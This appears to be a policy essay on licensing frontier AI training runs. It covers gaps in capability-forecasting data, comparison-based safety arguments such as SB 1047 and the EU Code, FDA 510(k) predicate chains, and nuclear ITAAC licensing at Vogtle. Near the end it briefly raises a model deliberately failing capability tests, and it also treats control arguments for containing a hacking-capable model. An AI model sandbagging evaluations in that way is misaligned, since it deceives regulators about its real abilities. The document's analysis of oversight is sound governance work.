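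Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data were inadequate for this. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* audits the data on 62 models up to 12 August 2026, 27 of them closed and 35 with downloadable weights. Training compute is public for all of the open models but missing for 19 of the closed ones, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. METR had measured horizons for 26 models, all closed. Only seven models have both a compute estimate and a horizon, which a forecaster needs to work out how one depends on the other.

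Costa warns against treating a line drawn through the seven points as a law. The models come from a narrow period and differ in data, methods and running time as well as compute. Figures are also missing more often for better models, because companies have become more secretive as their models have improved.

Changes in the tests are a further problem. Costa compared seven models on METR's old and new sets of tasks. If one model had twice the horizon of another on the old set, it typically had 2.3 times the horizon on the new one. The measured pace of progress therefore depends on the set. For models since 2023, METR's doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. With only seven models, the comparison could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more, and detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models.

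The record also relies heavily on METR's task-length programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit. Costa calculates that the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. A mistake in METR's tasks would affect most of the record, as the corrections in January and March showed on a small scale.

A regulator could fix the compute part of this problem by collecting compute figures in confidence, and could also collect scores for unreleased models. It could then check a forecast against the same company's earlier runs, which is much closer to what a safety case needs than any public trend.

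### The size of the errors

Scores, hours and index points are hard to compare, so the table converts the errors into time where possible. "Early" means AI reached the level before the forecast date, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison: an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | 8 months early |
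| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 | At least 12 months early |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | At least 12 months early |
| METR's seven-month trend: 3.1 hours in February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 14 months early |
| Anthropic's earlier trend: 156 on its index in April 2026 | About 161 | About 4 months early |
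| Survey: 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Survey: 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 81% by the end of 2025 | More than 6 months late |
| Greenblatt: possibly 8 hours by August 2025 | About 12 hours in February 2026 | About 6 months late |

The largest measured error in the dangerous direction, with abilities arriving sooner than forecast, is 14 months. This excludes Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2030, which missed by more but looked further ahead than any training plan would. A developer that relied on a trend like these would have to show that its model would still be safe with the abilities forecast for 14 months later. At the pace of Anthropic's index before Mythos Preview, 14 months of progress is about 18 points, not far from the 22-point gain between GPT-4o and o3. Task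 length would grow by a factor of four over the same period, or a factor of five by November 2026. A planned model with a forecast horizon of 8 hours would therefore need a safety argument that still held at 32 to 40 hours.

The allowance for later prompting, tools and fine-tuning comes on top of this, because the forecasts cover what testers measure soon after release. Adding both in full might count some gains twice, since longer running times helped cause the surprises.

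Nobody can have much confidence in a margin of 14 months. If the nine errors in the table were independent and the next one came from the same distribution, it would have a 1 in 10 chance of being worse than all nine. A reviewer would need 19 past errors to be 95% confident that the next would be no worse than any of them, and 99 past errors to reach the 99% confidence that each link of the inability argument requires. The nine errors are also far from independent. Three of them use METR's tasks, and most of the low forecasts failed because people doubted that the faster pace since 2024 would last. If the table contains only three independent errors, the chance that the next one is worse than all of them rises to 1 in 4.

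Forecasts of individual models would be better evidence. Before each training run, a developer could file a forecast of the model's loss, general ability and dangerous-capability scores with the regulator, which could compare it with the finished model. Companies now release several models a year, so one developer might produce 19 forecasts in only a few years. But the developer will have changed its methods several times by then, so the errors in its early forecasts may be of little use for predicting the errors in its later ones.

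## Arguing by comparison with models already in use

Errors in a forecast matter less if the planned model will be clearly weaker than one that millions of people already use. The developer can then argue that the planned model will be no more capable than this reference model, that the reference model has caused no unacceptable harm, and that the new one will therefore add little risk. This replaces the inability argument's last two claims, which concern the danger threshold, with claims about a reference model that testers can examine. The comparison also still holds if the tests understate both models' abilities by the same amount.

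### What the comparison takes for granted

The developer still has to forecast the planned model's abilities. The conclusion also depends on four premises about the reference model and the world around it.

**The reference model is acceptably safe.** A clean record is weak evidence of this when the harm is rare. If disasters happen at random at a constant rate, and none has happened in T years of use, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/T a year. One clean year rules out only rates above about three disasters a year. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets an objective of one in ten million per year, which would take about 30 million clean years to support. Experience of use is much better evidence about frequent, visible harms such as fraud. For rare harms, somebody must have shown by other means that the reference model is safe, and any mistake they made carries over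 to the comparison. The reference model may also become dangerous as elicitation improves, after other developers have relied on it.

**The comparison covers every relevant ability.** A model can score below the reference model on general benchmarks but above it in biology, for instance because its developer trained it on more biological data.

**The safeguards match.** Suppose the reference model runs only on its developer's servers, which block requests about pathogens. A somewhat weaker model with downloadable weights could be more dangerous, because users can remove its safeguards.

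**Harm does not grow with the number of such models.** If each of n models independently has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p at 1%, ten models give a 10% chance and fifty give 39%, even if none is worse than the first. The formula exaggerates the danger from an attacker who can already use the reference model and gains little from another like it. But every new company gives thieves another target and banned users another place to try, and a misaligned model can do harm without any attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also treats catastrophic risk as depending on many developers. A regulator who approves each model because it adds only a little risk still needs a limit on the total risk.

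### California's determination before training

California's legislature considered writing a comparative argument into law. The first version of Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and others likely to perform about as well. Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included enabling mass casualties with biological weapons or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

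The bill allowed the developer to reach this conclusion by comparing the planned model with a suitable reference model, if the planned model "will have lower performance on all benchmarks" commonly used for leading models. The reference could be a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or one that already had a positive determination. The developer had to certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer without a determination could still train the model unless an unreasonable risk remained, but it first needed strong security, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol.

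The word "lower" kept the standard from drifting upwards, since each model in a chain of comparisons had to score below the one before. But the clause was poorly targeted in other ways. A model outside the bill's scope was by definition weaker than a typical 10<sup>26</sup> model of 2024, so a covered model could score below it only if it used its compute poorly or specialised in something that general benchmarks do not measure. A huge model trained mainly on biological sequences might have qualified under this wording. Comparing a new model with one that already had a determination made more sense, but somebody had to obtain the first determination, most likely by testing a finished model.

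By April, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had made the determination an optional "limited duty exemption". It also required the planned model to have no "greater general capability" than the reference model. A developer that made a mistake in good faith still complied if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until the usual protections were in place. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyses the March version, notes that a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination could not use this good-faith provision.

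The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it until deciding that it qualified. Developers could adopt the bill's protections instead of using the exemption, so the chamber was wrong to conclude that the bill would prevent them from training frontier models altogether. It had better reason to doubt that anyone could justify the exemption for a frontier model before training it.

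The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the chamber with approval and calls it confusing to assess a model before it exists. The committee also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated every model above a compute threshold as risky. This objection is weaker, because compute is only a rough sign of danger and a developer behind the leaders can use a lot of it without catching up. In June 2024 the committee proposed amendments that would remove the exemption and require every developer of a covered model to have protections in place before training and to assess the model's risks before use. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

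### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union applies the comparison after training. Its 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk if:

- it foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about
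- the model scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, apart from negligible differences
- it knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk

The company can then skip independent external testing for that risk, and does not have to give outside evaluators access to the model after release. These conditions cover hazardous abilities and safeguards much better than California's clause did, though they do not address the number of models. The company must already have run the tests, so it cannot claim this status for a model it has not trained yet, but it could use the conditions as a target for the training plan.

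The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter's publication. The company must also know enough about the model. Under the chapter, a company is assumed to know enough about its own models, but for anyone else's it needs everything required for a full assessment, including the weights. A company therefore cannot normally use a rival's closed model as its reference. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a more likely use, in which a company trains Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to the smaller models and rely on the comparison.

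If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. That is a long time to keep a model in use after the main evidence for its safety has failed.

For security, the chapter instead compares a model with those whose weights anyone can download. A company need not follow the chapter's security rules for a model that is less capable than at least one of these. This can make sense even if the downloadable model is dangerous, since a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free.

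### Medical devices and moving references

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of experience with approval by comparison, through a route called 510(k) that took its present form after a 1976 law. The maker of a medical device can usually avoid the full review that the riskiest devices need by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective.

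A newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, so devices can become less and less like the original even if each comparison is reasonable. Many of the original predicates were on sale before the 1976 law, and the FDA had never assessed them. The EU likewise accepts comparisons with models that were already on the market, although a company cannot rely on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to think the risk is unacceptable. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, concluded that 510(k) could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it.

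Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. The FDA had cleared the implant, DePuy's ASR XL, without requiring a clinical trial. Its ancestry included 95 devices over more than five decades, and surgeons had stopped using some of the early metal-on-metal designs among them because so many failed. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, when British data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

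One bad implant does not show that chains of predicates usually fail. Kadakia and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) studied more devices and found that those whose predicates had a recall in the FDA's most serious category were about six times as likely to have one themselves. Some of that difference may arise because certain types of device are risky whatever their predicates. Most cleared devices never have such a recall. The FDA normally still accepts a device as a predicate after a voluntary recall, so the EU's rule for AI models is stricter on this point.

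AI models are harder to compare than hip implants. An implant has one intended use, while a frontier model has many possible uses, and some of the dangerous ones are unknown. Developers also train new models to be more capable than earlier ones, so small differences between successive models tend to add up rather than cancel out.

Suppose a regulator has fully tested a reference model that gets each step of a long cyberattack right 75% of the time. The regulator then approves any planned model whose accuracy per step will be within 5% of the last approved model's. Each of the next five models uses the whole allowance. The last column gives each model's chance of completing a 20-step attack if mistakes at different steps are independent.

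| Model | Accuracy on each step | Increase over the reference | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 75.0% | None | 0.3% |
| Model 1 | 78.8% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Model 2 | 82.7% | 10% | 2% |
| Model 3 | 86.8% | 16% | 6% |
| Model 4 | 91.2% | 22% | 16% |
| Model 5 | 95.7% | 28% | 42% |

Every approval follows the rule, yet Model 5 is about 130 times as likely to complete the attack as the only model the regulator fully tested. If the regulator had compared each model with the original reference, Model 2 would have needed a full test. Even Model 1 is more than twice as likely to succeed as the reference, so the regulator should also apply the 5% limit to success on the whole attack.

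### Fixed references and growth triggers

A fixed reference prevents this kind of drift. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an undated example draft for developers behind the frontier, uses leading models from about 2024 as its reference. The developer's models must score below set limits on general ability, and well below both the reference models and human experts on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. They also must not be specially trained on chemical or biological data, which closes the gap in California's clause. The developer fits scaling laws to estimate how much compute would take a model past the limits, and shares its estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months.

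METR leaves the limits blank, and the choice of reference model matters a lot. On a test of laboratory protocols, GPT-4o scored 57%, o1-preview 73% and human experts 79%. A limit just below o1-preview's score would allow a much stronger model than one just below GPT-4o's.

Once a developer passes any of the limits, the draft requires a third party to approve a "pre-scaleup" safety case before further training of its leading models. The developer must then either argue from its own test results and scaling laws that the next model will stay below the danger thresholds, or adopt the necessary safeguards. The draft is still a template, and METR warns that this part may be inadequate for companies at the frontier. METR (2025) also offers a safety framework template that has a section on similarly safe or safer models.

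At least one company has adopted a comparison of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which sets out the rules of twelve companies as of December 2025. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. Otherwise, G42 tests its model in more depth.

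Other companies' rules specify how much a model may improve before it needs fresh testing. Some use effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute. If a developer's compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, its effective compute rises ninefold. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's performance on risk-related tests corresponded to at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed that way. Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also triggered one. At a ninefold annual increase, a developer would reach the fourfold limit in about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually apply first.

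The fourfold rule accounts for gradual growth because it compares each new model with the last one that had a full assessment. If each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth model after the assessed one has 5.1 times its effective compute and needs a new assessment. If the rule compared each model only with its predecessor, none of the four would need one.

Naver, a South Korean company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, and uses compute as an indicator of performance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't specify a multiple in the rules METR quotes. OpenAI tests incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and Google DeepMind looks for a "material increase in performance". These criteria could cover a jump in capability that doesn't show up in compute, but they leave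 more to the company's judgement.

Even the numerical rules are hard to use before training, because the developer must predict how much its new methods will help. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer then mentioned in its policy. It said existing techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. In February 2026, the company rewrote its policy around published reports on the risks of its models. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July.

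Companies also use baselines fixed at a past date to define what counts as help from AI. To judge whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline. If the baseline moved every year, each new model might seem to add little to what the previous one offered.

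### Followers and leaders

The comparison works best for developers that follow others, provided they stay far enough behind. For biological weapons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a plausible reference, because Anthropic's tests ruled out its being able to give serious help. It scored 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. To leave room for an unexpected gain as large as the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, a developer would have to plan for a score of about 118, which is below GPT-4o's. A developer using methods that others have already used and measured might justify a margin of 7 points, about a year of the steady improvement Ivanov found, and plan for about 133.

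Those figures apply to a developer that relies only on its model's inability to cause harm. A developer could instead compare its model with a much stronger one, such as one of the most capable recent Claude models, but it would then have to match the safeguards that made that model acceptable. Anthropic would probably have to let the developer see how those safeguards work. A follower whose model will be weaker than an open-weight model has an easier case, at least for misuse, because attackers can already download something better. Refusing the follower permission would do little to stop them, even if the open-weight model is itself too dangerous.

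The argument fails for a developer that plans to build the most capable model in the world, or the best one at hacking, because no reference model exists. The developer can use its own last model only to judge how large the next step will be. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 in this way when it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than it. When Anthropic published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said that ruling out its next threshold for automated AI research was getting harder. The leading developer's latest model may therefore be a doubtful reference even for the developers behind it.

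A rule that spares companies that follow most of the work gives them a reason to let others go first, but the commercial rewards of leading are probably large enough that few would wait.

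## The nuclear case: licences granted before construction and checked by tests afterwards

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for developers that have no reference model. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can grant a company a single licence to build and operate a reactor before construction starts, on condition that the finished plant passes tests written into the licence. Two reactors have completed this process, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

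### From two licences to one

For decades, a company could license a nuclear plant only in two steps: it got a construction permit, built much of the plant, and then needed an operating licence to run it. A preliminary design was enough for the permit because the NRC made its final judgement on safety later. Taylor (1992), then the NRC's executive director for operations, explained in *Use of Design Acceptance Criteria During 10 CFR Part 52 Design Certification* that by then the reviewers had information about the parts the company had actually bought and installed.

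The evidence was good, but it came so late that the company could end up with a finished plant and no permission to run it. The NRC added an alternative route in *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989), the rule that created Part 52 of its regulations. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the aim was to make licensing more efficient and predictable. Under Part 52, the NRC can certify a standard reactor design once, for several companies to use. It can also issue a combined licence for construction and operation.

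The combined licence moves most of the safety review to the start, so the company must finish most of its design by then. Chilk (1991), in *Requirements for Design Certification Under 10 CFR Part 52*, recorded the NRC commissioners' requirement that a certified design be complete for everything that could affect safe operation, except site-specific features and adjustments to fit the hardware the builder eventually bought. In return, the company gets some assurance that the licence's terms will not change. Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Subpart C—Combined Licenses*, the NRC can alter the terms of an issued licence only through a few restricted procedures.

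### How the tests work

The conditions in the licence are called inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, or ITAAC. The licence sets them out in a table with columns for the design commitment, how the company must check it, and the result that counts as a pass. The acceptance criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant as licensed and will operate it that way.

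The company carries out the checks. It may keep building at its own risk before the NRC has accepted any of the results. When it completes an item, it sends the NRC a closure notice that explains what it did and why the result passes. If it later learns something that undermines the result, it must report this and show that the item still passes. If any items are unfinished 225 days before the planned date for loading fuel, it must describe how it will complete them. After the company reports that every item is complete, the NRC decides under section 52.103(g) whether the plant meets all the criteria. The company cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets them.

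Outsiders have a narrow right to object at this stage. At least 180 days before fuel loading, the NRC publishes a notice, and anyone whose interests the plant may affect has 60 days to request a hearing. The request must make an initial case that the plant does not or will not meet a particular criterion, and that the consequences would undermine adequate protection of the public. It cannot reopen the question of whether the design is safe. If the NRC grants a hearing, it can still let the plant run in the meantime if it judges that the public will be adequately protected.

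One of the items at Vogtle concerned the paint inside the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), the NRC's review of the project, gives the criterion as a dry film density "greater than or equal to 100 pounds per cubic foot". Paint can flake off during an accident, and light flakes could drift onto the screens that protect the emergency cooling system and clog them. Heavy flakes tend to sink, since water weighs about 62 pounds per cubic foot.

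The NRC found that one batch of paint had a density of 99.88. The company had to write an analysis showing that the paint was acceptable, and the NRC had to review it. Nist and Lopez-Santiago consider this a waste of effort and recommend criteria with some tolerance. They are probably right about the paint, but the fixed number was useful because nobody could quietly decide that 99.88 was close enough. The company could resolve the matter by analysis because engineers understand how density affects the way paint flakes move in water.

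### The record at Vogtle

| | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| NRC issues the combined licence | 10 February 2012 | 10 February 2012 |
| Company reports all ITAAC complete | 29 July 2022 | 20 July 2023 |
| NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria | 3 August 2022 | 28 July 2023 |
| Direct inspection by the NRC up to that finding | about 31,600 hours | about 17,200 hours |

Vogtle 3 began commercial operation on 31 July 2023, after almost a year of loading fuel and testing. By 2022 the project was years behind schedule and billions of dollars over budget, according to Industrial Info Resources. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction. Another company received licences in March 2012 for two reactors of the same design at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, but abandoned the half-built reactors in 2017.

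Licensing does not seem to have caused the delays. Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC did not hold up construction unnecessarily. They work for the NRC, but the dates support their conclusion for the last stage. The NRC made its finding five days after the company's final notice for Vogtle 3 and eight days after the one for Vogtle 4, so no hearing can have delayed either reactor by much at that point.

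The NRC could decide so quickly because it had been checking the work for years. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* describes how staff read every closure notice and rejected those that gave too little information. Staff also selected about 37% of the items for inspection, choosing the ones where an inspection was most likely to reveal a serious flaw. The licence originally had 875 items, but the NRC allowed the company to merge some and delete duplicates, which left 398 by the end. Merging reduced paperwork, but work finished early could then stay formally open until the last part of a large item was complete.

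The inspections caught mistakes. In one case, NRC inspectors found that builders had wrongly installed two lines for sensing the water level in a tank that supplies the reactor in an emergency, and the company reworked them. At Vogtle 3, the NRC recorded 121 inspection findings. Of these, 64 affected an acceptance criterion, and the NRC gave all 64 its lowest significance rating.

The two most serious findings were that builders had run safety-related electrical cables too close to other cables, and that the company had failed to notice and correct this promptly. Neither finding affected any acceptance criterion, so a regulator that looked only at the listed tests could have missed the problem. The NRC discovered it in 2021 through a special inspection of construction quality, and the company traced it to project leaders who had not fully applied the quality rules. A regulator of AI training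 would likewise need to watch how the developer works as well as collect test scores.

Vogtle 4 needed little more than half the inspection hours of Vogtle 3, partly because the NRC had trimmed its programme in the later years, but also because builders and inspectors were working with the same design for the second time. An AI regulator should not expect the same reduction from one frontier model to the next, because developers keep changing their methods.

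### Arguments over agreed tests

The company and the NRC had agreed on the tests in advance, but they disagreed about what some of them meant. One item required the company to check the barriers that keep out intruders. The company thought it only had to inspect the barriers' layout, while the NRC expected proof that they worked. The company eventually did the extra testing.

Other items required tests under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, conditions that the licence did not define. Testing one set of valves at full operating conditions would have released the contents of a pressurised vessel into the containment building.

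Precise wording caused trouble too. One flow test specified nitrogen, but the plant's nitrogen system was not ready. Compressed air would have worked just as well, yet the company had to apply for a licence amendment to use it. Another item required the company to inspect the installed sheaths on certain temperature-sensor cables before loading fuel, but the sheaths could be installed only after fuel was loaded. The NRC had to amend that item as well.

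Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend that tests specify only the elements that matter and define their terms. They also found it useful for the company and the NRC to walk through difficult items together before the real test. An AI developer and its regulator could do this with the developer's previous model and would find many of the ambiguities before the new training run started.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

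In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its rules wholesale. As of 17 July 2026, the date of the eCFR text, the revision had not changed the central provisions. The section on notices during construction last changed in 2012, and the section on the final finding and hearing last changed in 2024.

The changes have mostly affected earlier stages. The law requires the NRC to hold a hearing before it issues certain reactor licences. An April rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), removed the list of environmental findings that officials had to make at these hearings. In June the NRC moved the hearings from the end of its review to an early stage, but left the process for formal legal challenges unchanged, according to Exchange Monitor (2026).

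In July the NRC proposed a much larger, 553-page overhaul. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal would let companies depart from some parts of a certified design without seeking an exemption. The NRC justifies this change partly by experience at Vogtle. Its chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of the year.

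The first major reactor rule completed under the order came in October. It lets applicants for commercial licences use test data and analyses from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (Hale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). The NRC still makes its own judgement about the commercial plant. A demonstration reactor is the nuclear counterpart of a proxy run, but engineers understand how results from one reactor apply to another much better than developers understand how results from a proxy run apply to a frontier model.

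Some developers of new kinds of reactor are using the old two-step route instead of the combined licence. The NRC (2026) has announced its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor. The agency also decided against a combined licence in its proposed rules for very small reactors, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), because ITAAC were designed for water-cooled reactors and the hearing on them could lengthen the process. Speed is clearly part of the motive, but a combined licence is also most useful to a company with a finished design to build, and developers of new technology often don't have one.

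### Design acceptance criteria

Part 52 makes some allowance for unfinished designs. In the early 1990s, General Electric and Combustion Engineering asked the NRC to certify new reactors but left out some of the detail that reviewers normally expected. In some areas, such as digital controls, technology was changing so quickly that it made little sense to fix the details years before construction. In others, such as the stresses in pipes, the final calculations depended on parts that nobody had bought yet.

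Taylor proposed to fill these gaps with design acceptance criteria, which are limits, methods and procedures that the NRC approves in place of the missing design. The company completes the design later and shows, as part of the ITAAC, that it has met these criteria. Taylor expected to need them in four areas for General Electric's reactor: piping, radiation shielding, the control room, and instruments and controls.

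For piping, the NRC would examine sample calculations and approve the method. The company would later repeat the calculations with measurements from the real plant. The control room was harder because how people would respond to it also mattered. The NRC would first fix a minimum set of alarms, displays and controls. It would then set requirements for the team designing the rest and for its procedures, with inspections at key points. Later the company would test the design with people at the controls.

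The control-room approach is the closest nuclear parallel to approving an untrained model. The developer cannot show the regulator the finished weights, but it can commit to a team, a method, a set of limits and a series of tests. The regulator can check each stage as the developer reaches it.

The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety supported design acceptance criteria for limited uses, but wanted defined limits on which systems they covered and how far they went, according to a 1992 NRC transcript. In a later letter, published by the NRC, the committee judged that General Electric's four areas appeared to fit its recommendations.

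Taylor also saw a risk that unfinished systems might affect one another in ways reviewers could not foresee, so applicants would have to identify possible interactions. He thought the criteria could lead to more and broader hearings just before operation. A company might satisfy a criterion early in construction, with the NRC's agreement, and face a legal challenge to it years later. He admitted that the criteria for digital controls would be "general in nature" because several designs might be acceptable.

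The approach was also hard to reconcile with a principle the commissioners had set out a year earlier. Chilk's memo says that ITAAC are "not to be used to reach a final conclusion on any safety question" about the design. The NRC was supposed to settle those questions first and use the tests only to confirm that the company had built what it promised. Taylor answered that the NRC would still reach its conclusion in advance, by approving criteria strict enough that no later detail consistent with them could change it.

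That is a reasonable answer for pipes, because engineers can calculate the stress in a pipe and know how much it can bear. It is less convincing for a control room, since a qualified team can follow every procedure and still design a confusing display. The later tests with operators must therefore supply some of the safety evidence. The NRC could tolerate this in a few parts of a plant whose design was otherwise complete, but with a frontier model the unfinished part would include almost everything the regulator wanted to know.

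### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

An AI regulator could copy several features of the nuclear system. It could set the tests before training, when neither the regulator nor the developer knows which ones the model will pass. It could make the developer run the tests and prove the results, while the regulator's staff read every report and repeated a sample of the tests. And it could forbid the developer to release the model, or use it internally, until the model had met every criterion.

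Tests on a nuclear plant show only that the company has built the plant it described. To show that such a plant is safe, the company relies on an analysis it submitted before construction. For example, an applicant for a combined licence must assume that the reactor core has released radioactive material into the containment building. It then uses the building's leak rate, the clean-up systems and the local weather to calculate how much radiation would reach people outside. The calculated dose to someone at the boundary of the controlled area around the plant must not exceed 25 rem in any two-hour period. If a test later shows that the building leaks no faster than the applicant assumed, that part of the calculation holds for the real plant.

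No such calculation connects a training plan to a model's behaviour. A regulator could confirm that a developer had used exactly the data, compute and methods it declared, and still not know whether the model could attack a power grid. The developer can only forecast such capabilities.

The nuclear calculation begins by assuming a serious failure, which makes it more like a control argument than an inability argument. A developer could similarly assume that its planned model will be an expert hacker and show that its servers would still contain it. This is a promising way to use the nuclear example, but the developer would have to guess how capable a hacker to assume, whereas the reactor's designers know how much radioactive material the core can hold.

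The timing of the danger also differs. A new reactor holds no nuclear fuel until the NRC has made its finding, so a plant that fails a test poses no radiation risk while it sits unfinished. The sheaths on the sensor cables caused trouble because nobody could inspect them before loading fuel. Every test of a finished model likewise comes after the danger has begun, because somebody could already steal the weights.

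ITAAC also expire after the NRC's finding, except any that are subject to a hearing, and other rules then cover changes to the plant. Expiry makes sense for a pipe, but not for a model that can become more dangerous as prompts and tools improve.

A regulator that copied the combined licence in full would also promise not to reopen safety questions it had never been able to answer. The old construction permit is a better precedent because it let a company start work from a preliminary design and left the final judgement until there was something to inspect. Its disadvantage, for AI developers as for reactor builders, is that the regulator can refuse approval after they have spent the money.

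### A draft criterion for a model

A regulator could write an acceptance criterion for a model in the same three columns:

| Commitment | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot break into a company's network and take control of it without human help. | After the developer fixes the weights, an outside laboratory fine-tunes a copy so that it no longer refuses. It gives the copy the best available agent software and 50 million tokens per attempt, and sets it to attack 20 unpublished practice networks, 15 times each. | The model does not take control of any network in 300 attempts. |

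The developer and the regulator would soon argue about "best available", much as the two sides at Vogtle argued about "pre-operational". If the criterion named a particular program instead, that program could be out of date by the time training ended. The regulator could therefore name a minimum standard and let the developer use anything better.

The small number of attempts is a weakness that the laboratory can fix by paying for more. If the model fails all 300 and the attempts are independent, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the model's success rate is below about 1%. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 failed attempts. At the average of $10 that AISI paid for runs of this size, these would cost $300,000, which is small compared with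 the cost of training a frontier model.

The more serious weakness is the step from the third column back to the first. Engineers can draw a conclusion about safety from a density of 100 pounds per cubic foot because they know how heavy flakes behave in water. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a model that fails on 20 practice networks should also fail on a real one, which may have a flaw that none of the 20 shares. The model might also have failed on purpose. Running 30,000 attempts on the same networks would measure its performance on them very precisely but reveal little about its performance on others. Building 200 different networks would help more, but they would still test only the kinds of attack that somebody had already thought of.

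## Making the training plan a binding condition, and deciding which changes need new approval

A forecast of a model's abilities holds only for the training plan it was based on. If a developer wins approval for one plan and follows another, the approval covers a different model from the one being built. A regulator that relies on the forecast therefore has to write the plan into the licence and decide how far the developer may depart from it before needing new approval.

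### Salvador's scheme

The most detailed proposal, Salvador's *Certified Safe*, adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new types of aircraft and assigns it to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. Any training run planned to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would pass through five phases, and the developer would need the agency's consent at the end of each.

In the first phase the developer consults the agency informally and reports how much compute it plans to use. The agency can also take in a somewhat smaller run if the design is unusual. Next, the developer applies for a Training Authorization, and a board of officials and independent experts examines the application. It has five parts:

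- a full specification of the architecture and training data, and where the developer plans to deploy the model
- a timeline, with the number of operations for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
- predicted scores at checkpoints, which are saved copies of the half-trained model, with a tolerance range around each prediction
- safety measures for the training period, including a buffer for abilities somewhat beyond those predicted
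- the data centres, and the level of attacker each can keep out

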